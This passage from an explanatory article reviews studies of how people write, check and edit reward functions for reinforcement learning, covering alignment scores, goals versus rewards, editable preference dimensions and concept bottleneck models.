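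Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed substantially from what they wanted. 68% also *overfitted* their reward, meaning that it suited the training algorithm and settings they had chosen, but another reward would have worked better across a wider range of them.

Booth and colleagues traced some of these errors to a habit of scoring each situation on its own. Suppose an expert gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for not being hungry. This order looks sensible, but if the food and water are six steps apart, the best policy is never to eat. An agent that eats does so for about ten steps, walks six steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, and walks six steps back, hungry but no longer thirsty. That earns 10 − 6 + 4.8 = 8.8 in 22 steps, or 0.4 per step. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty about one step in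 ten and earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 per step. The expert did not consider how the rewards add up over time, although the list of features is complete and the measurements are correct.

### Help from an alignment score

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same task to test whether a single number could help. Their *alignment score* compares a person's ranking of some recorded runs with the ranking that the reward produces. If there are no ties, it is

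$$\frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order. Take the driving reward of 10, 0 and −50 again, and add a risky car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest. It earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which puts it above a parked car. Most people would put it below. The four outcomes form six pairs, of which only this one is in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

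The study's 11 participants had experience with reinforcement learning. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips, and repeatedly chose between two rewards. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better.

| What participants saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% |
| The rewards and their alignment scores | 93% |
| The same, plus a plot of the runs ranked differently | 95% |

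When shown only the rewards, 55% of participants did no better than guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". But three participants chose correctly every time without help, so some people can read a reward this small.

The score had an advantage it would lack in practice. The "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that determined which reward was better, so the score nearly gave participants the answer. A real expert would make mistakes and need time to produce the ranking. The score also uses only a reward's total for each run, so an overseer could calculate it just as easily for a neural reward model. The gain from 65% to 93% therefore comes from comparing the reward with judgements of behaviour, which doesn't require a readable reward.

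Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set the weights themselves for the eight reward features in Lunar Lander, a task where a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and marked the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new totals for both clips in each pair. Six participants also saw the alignment score.

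Spacecraft trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the score and 20% of the time if not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The 20% is an average over five participants with a standard error of 20 points, which means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants who saw the score reported about 30% less workload, though they changed the weights almost as often (44 times on average, compared with 50).

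The researchers then fitted the eight weights to all 148 judgements automatically. A training method that maximises a smoothed version of the alignment score gave a 70% success rate, and the usual Bradley–Terry method gave 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. The game's standard weights achieved 100%, which neither the practitioners nor the software matched. The researchers also trained neural reward models for two other simulated robots, but no participant saw them.

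Learned weights can still be easy to check. Researchers learned a reward for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from examples of aggressive driving. Its collision penalty was close to zero, compared with 0.5 in the standard reward. Cars trained on it collided significantly more often, as anyone who read that one weight could have predicted.

Language models now do some of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated how well each had completed its task.

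Their ratings followed the benchmark's scores closely for a robot arm doing tasks such as pressing buttons (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for a robot assisting a patient (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so an overseer who checks a reward by watching the policy also needs measurements of what the video doesn't show.

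### People without training in AI

Experts may struggle partly because they write rewards for complicated tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave people without AI expertise three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that has to pick up a passenger and charge its battery.

The study compared two ways to describe what a robot should do. A goal listed the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". A reward was a table of the points earned for taking an action while some fact was true. One group watched a video of the robot and tried to write a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Another group read a correct goal or reward and picked the matching video out of three. The researchers expected goals to be easier for both tasks.

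| Task | Participants | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, original videos | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Write, videos marking facts that stop being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Write, with points for facts and not actions | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

The low figure for goals in the first row came mostly from people mistakenly including facts that were no longer true by the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase. Once the videos made these changes clear, goals and rewards did about equally well.

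Participants nevertheless strongly preferred goals, with 87% in each main group finding them easier than rewards. They had a good reason when writing, since rewards took nearly twice as long and were more tiring. The preference was just as strong when they predicted behaviour, even though accuracy, time and workload did not differ significantly. An interface that people like may therefore not help them predict what a system will do.

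The 91% also doesn't show that non-experts read rewards better than the practitioners who managed 65%, because the two groups did different tasks. Rani and colleagues used tasks without randomness, each with six or seven facts, and participants only had to match a correct reward to one of three videos. The practitioners had to compare two rewards in a task where thirst occurs at random and small numbers add up over 200 steps.

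In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah distinguish explanations that list features and weights from ones that demonstrate behaviour, and propose techniques for assessing whether a person has understood. They argue that people teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where its reward is wrong. The robot arm that named the feature it was uncertain about was based on the same idea. Their later experiment, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compares a range of explanations in scenarios of varying complexity.

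A breakdown of an agent's reward may not be enough for people to understand the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that split the agent's predicted future reward into types, some saw saliency maps of what it was attending to, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

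### Turning weights into sentences

People might find it easier to correct a reward that describes their own preferences. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films.

A language model can represent an option, such as a film, as a list of 4,096 unnamed numbers. A weighted sum of these numbers can predict a person's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, but 20 choices cannot determine 4,096 weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably prefers small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and an ordinary preference model gives no basis for favouring either explanation.

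Their method narrows the possible explanations to a short list of named dimensions:

1. The software picks pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. It groups the reasons into themes and turns the main ones into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. It compares pairs of options on each dimension, and the software converts these comparisons into a score for every option.
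5. For each dimension, the software finds the weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores.

The experiments used ten dimensions for films and ten for dilemmas. The film dimensions included emotional depth, action intensity, humour and suspense, and the dilemma dimensions included moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and financial prudence. The resulting reward mixes the two kinds of reward, with ten readable weights on features that a neural network measures.

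After each choice, the software showed the participant the preferences it was about to infer on the three dimensions where the two options differed most. It used sentences such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each sentence. Another could set each preference to one of five levels, which for films ranged from "prefer to skip" to "love".

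The software averages these answers into a set of suggested weights. Removing a sentence can cancel an inference but can't reverse it. Suppose the five levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the software makes four inferences about humour worth 2, 2, 1 and 2. If the person removes the second, it counts as zero and the average is 5/4 = 1.25. If they could change it to "aren't into", it would count as −1 and the average would be 4/4 = 1.

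The final weights $w$ are the ones that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice } t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - \bar{w} \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the weights make the person's choices probable. The second discourages large weights. The third pulls the weights towards the suggested ones, $\bar{w}$, and $\mu$ determines how strongly. With $\mu = 0$, the edits have no effect.

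### What the edits changed

Each participant made 20 choices. The software fitted two models to each person's answers and compared how well they predicted choices not used in the fitting. Participants then saw a profile from each model, listing the dimensions they supposedly cared about most and least, and said which described them better. In the table, accuracy is the gain in percentage points, and a positive profile rating means people preferred the edited profile.

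| Comparison | Dilemmas, accuracy | Dilemmas, profile | Films, accuracy | Films, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones | +8.1 | – | +6.8 | – |
| Keep or remove against no edits | +4.5 | +0.47 | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Five levels against no edits | +2.3 | +0.64 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The 8.1- and 6.8-point margins are over random dimensions, which are a weak baseline because ten random combinations of 4,096 numbers discard most of the useful information. A fairer test used the ten unnamed dimensions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these for dilemmas and about as well for films, so using readable dimensions did not reduce accuracy here. The study did not include a neural reward model trained end to end, which might have predicted choices better or worse than either set of dimensions.

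The edits raised accuracy in three of the four cases. They helped most when the software had only a few choices to work from, and less as it had more. Neither form of editing was consistently better. Keeping or removing sentences worked best for dilemmas but had no detectable effect for films.

Participants could edit only what was on the list. Someone who picked films for their actors could not tell the software, even though the 4,096 numbers included information about the cast. The ten dimensions account for only about 15% of the variation between options, roughly half of what the ten best unnamed dimensions capture. An overseer who relies on edits like these can correct a weight, but cannot add a missing feature or fix the score of a film that the language model has wrongly rated as funny.

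### When people approve of a reward that predicts no better

People preferred the edited profile in every condition, including the one where editing did not improve accuracy. Their preference was stronger there than with either form of editing for dilemmas, where accuracy did improve. They also rated the edited model's prediction as more accurate. But they rated only one prediction from each model, and seeing it before judging it may have influenced them.

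One likely reason is that the edited profile repeats what people have just told the software. Someone who has removed "You love action intensity" several times will probably prefer a profile that leaves it out, whether or not they later choose action films. Similarly, many participants in the kidney interviews accepted feature weights as a description of their reasoning even when their explanations involved thresholds.

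Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran the experiment with simulated participants, which suggests that the way the software converts edits into weights is partly responsible. People's poor knowledge of their own taste may therefore not be the main cause. Participants judged profiles made with the original settings, which relied too heavily on the edits, but the accuracy figures come from settings chosen after the experiment. The accuracy gains were generally smaller with the original settings, so the table may understate the gap between approval and accuracy.

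A person's approval of a reward is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose. An overseer needs to test the reward on choices that people make before they see any prediction. A developer could also test how informative approval is by reversing one weight in some profiles and counting how many people object. If nearly as many people approve of the altered profiles as of the unaltered ones, their approval is weak evidence that the weights are right.

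The more accurate profile isn't always the better one either. Suppose a woman tells the software she loves emotional depth, but she is tired that evening and chooses the action film in seven pairs out of ten. A profile based on her edits might predict three of those ten choices, and one based on her behaviour might predict seven. The second profile is better if the reward is meant to suggest a film for tonight, but the first might be better if it is meant to reflect what she would want on a calmer day. An overseer must measure both approval and accuracy, and notice that they disagree, before choosing between the profiles.

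### Correcting the features behind a prediction

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people change the weights. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) instead let people correct the grader's measurements. They used concept bottleneck models, which predict from named features alone.

In one experiment, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using features such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using features such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Some people had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some saw the answer and its six features, and some could also change those features and watch the answer update. The experiments therefore compared editable features with an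 AI system that gives no reasons, rather than with a neural reward model.

| Help from the model | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable features | 83% | 83% |

Seeing or editing the features did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with seeing only the model's answer, but it did help in some situations. When the model was wrong about an email, people who could see its features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. With sparrows, people were right 88% of the time on items where they changed a feature and 79% of the time on the others. There was no such difference for emails, perhaps because people can see whether a bird has a striped chest but may disagree about whether an email creates time pressure.

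People who could edit features left most of the errors in place, even though they could see them and fix them with a click. About a third never edited any features. Across the whole group, people changed 33% of the wrong features for sparrows and 22% for emails. They also changed 5% and 9%, respectively, of the features that were already right. The five most accurate people in each group earned a bonus, so participants had some reason to try.

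Excluding people who never edited anything raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. This may partly be because more motivated people were more likely to edit. But the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so motivation alone probably does not explain the increase.

People who used the editing tool were slightly less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice, which is reasonable after seeing its mistakes. Each correction changed the answer for only one email or one bird. The model could repeat the mistake on other items until someone collected the corrections and used them to retrain the part that detects the features.
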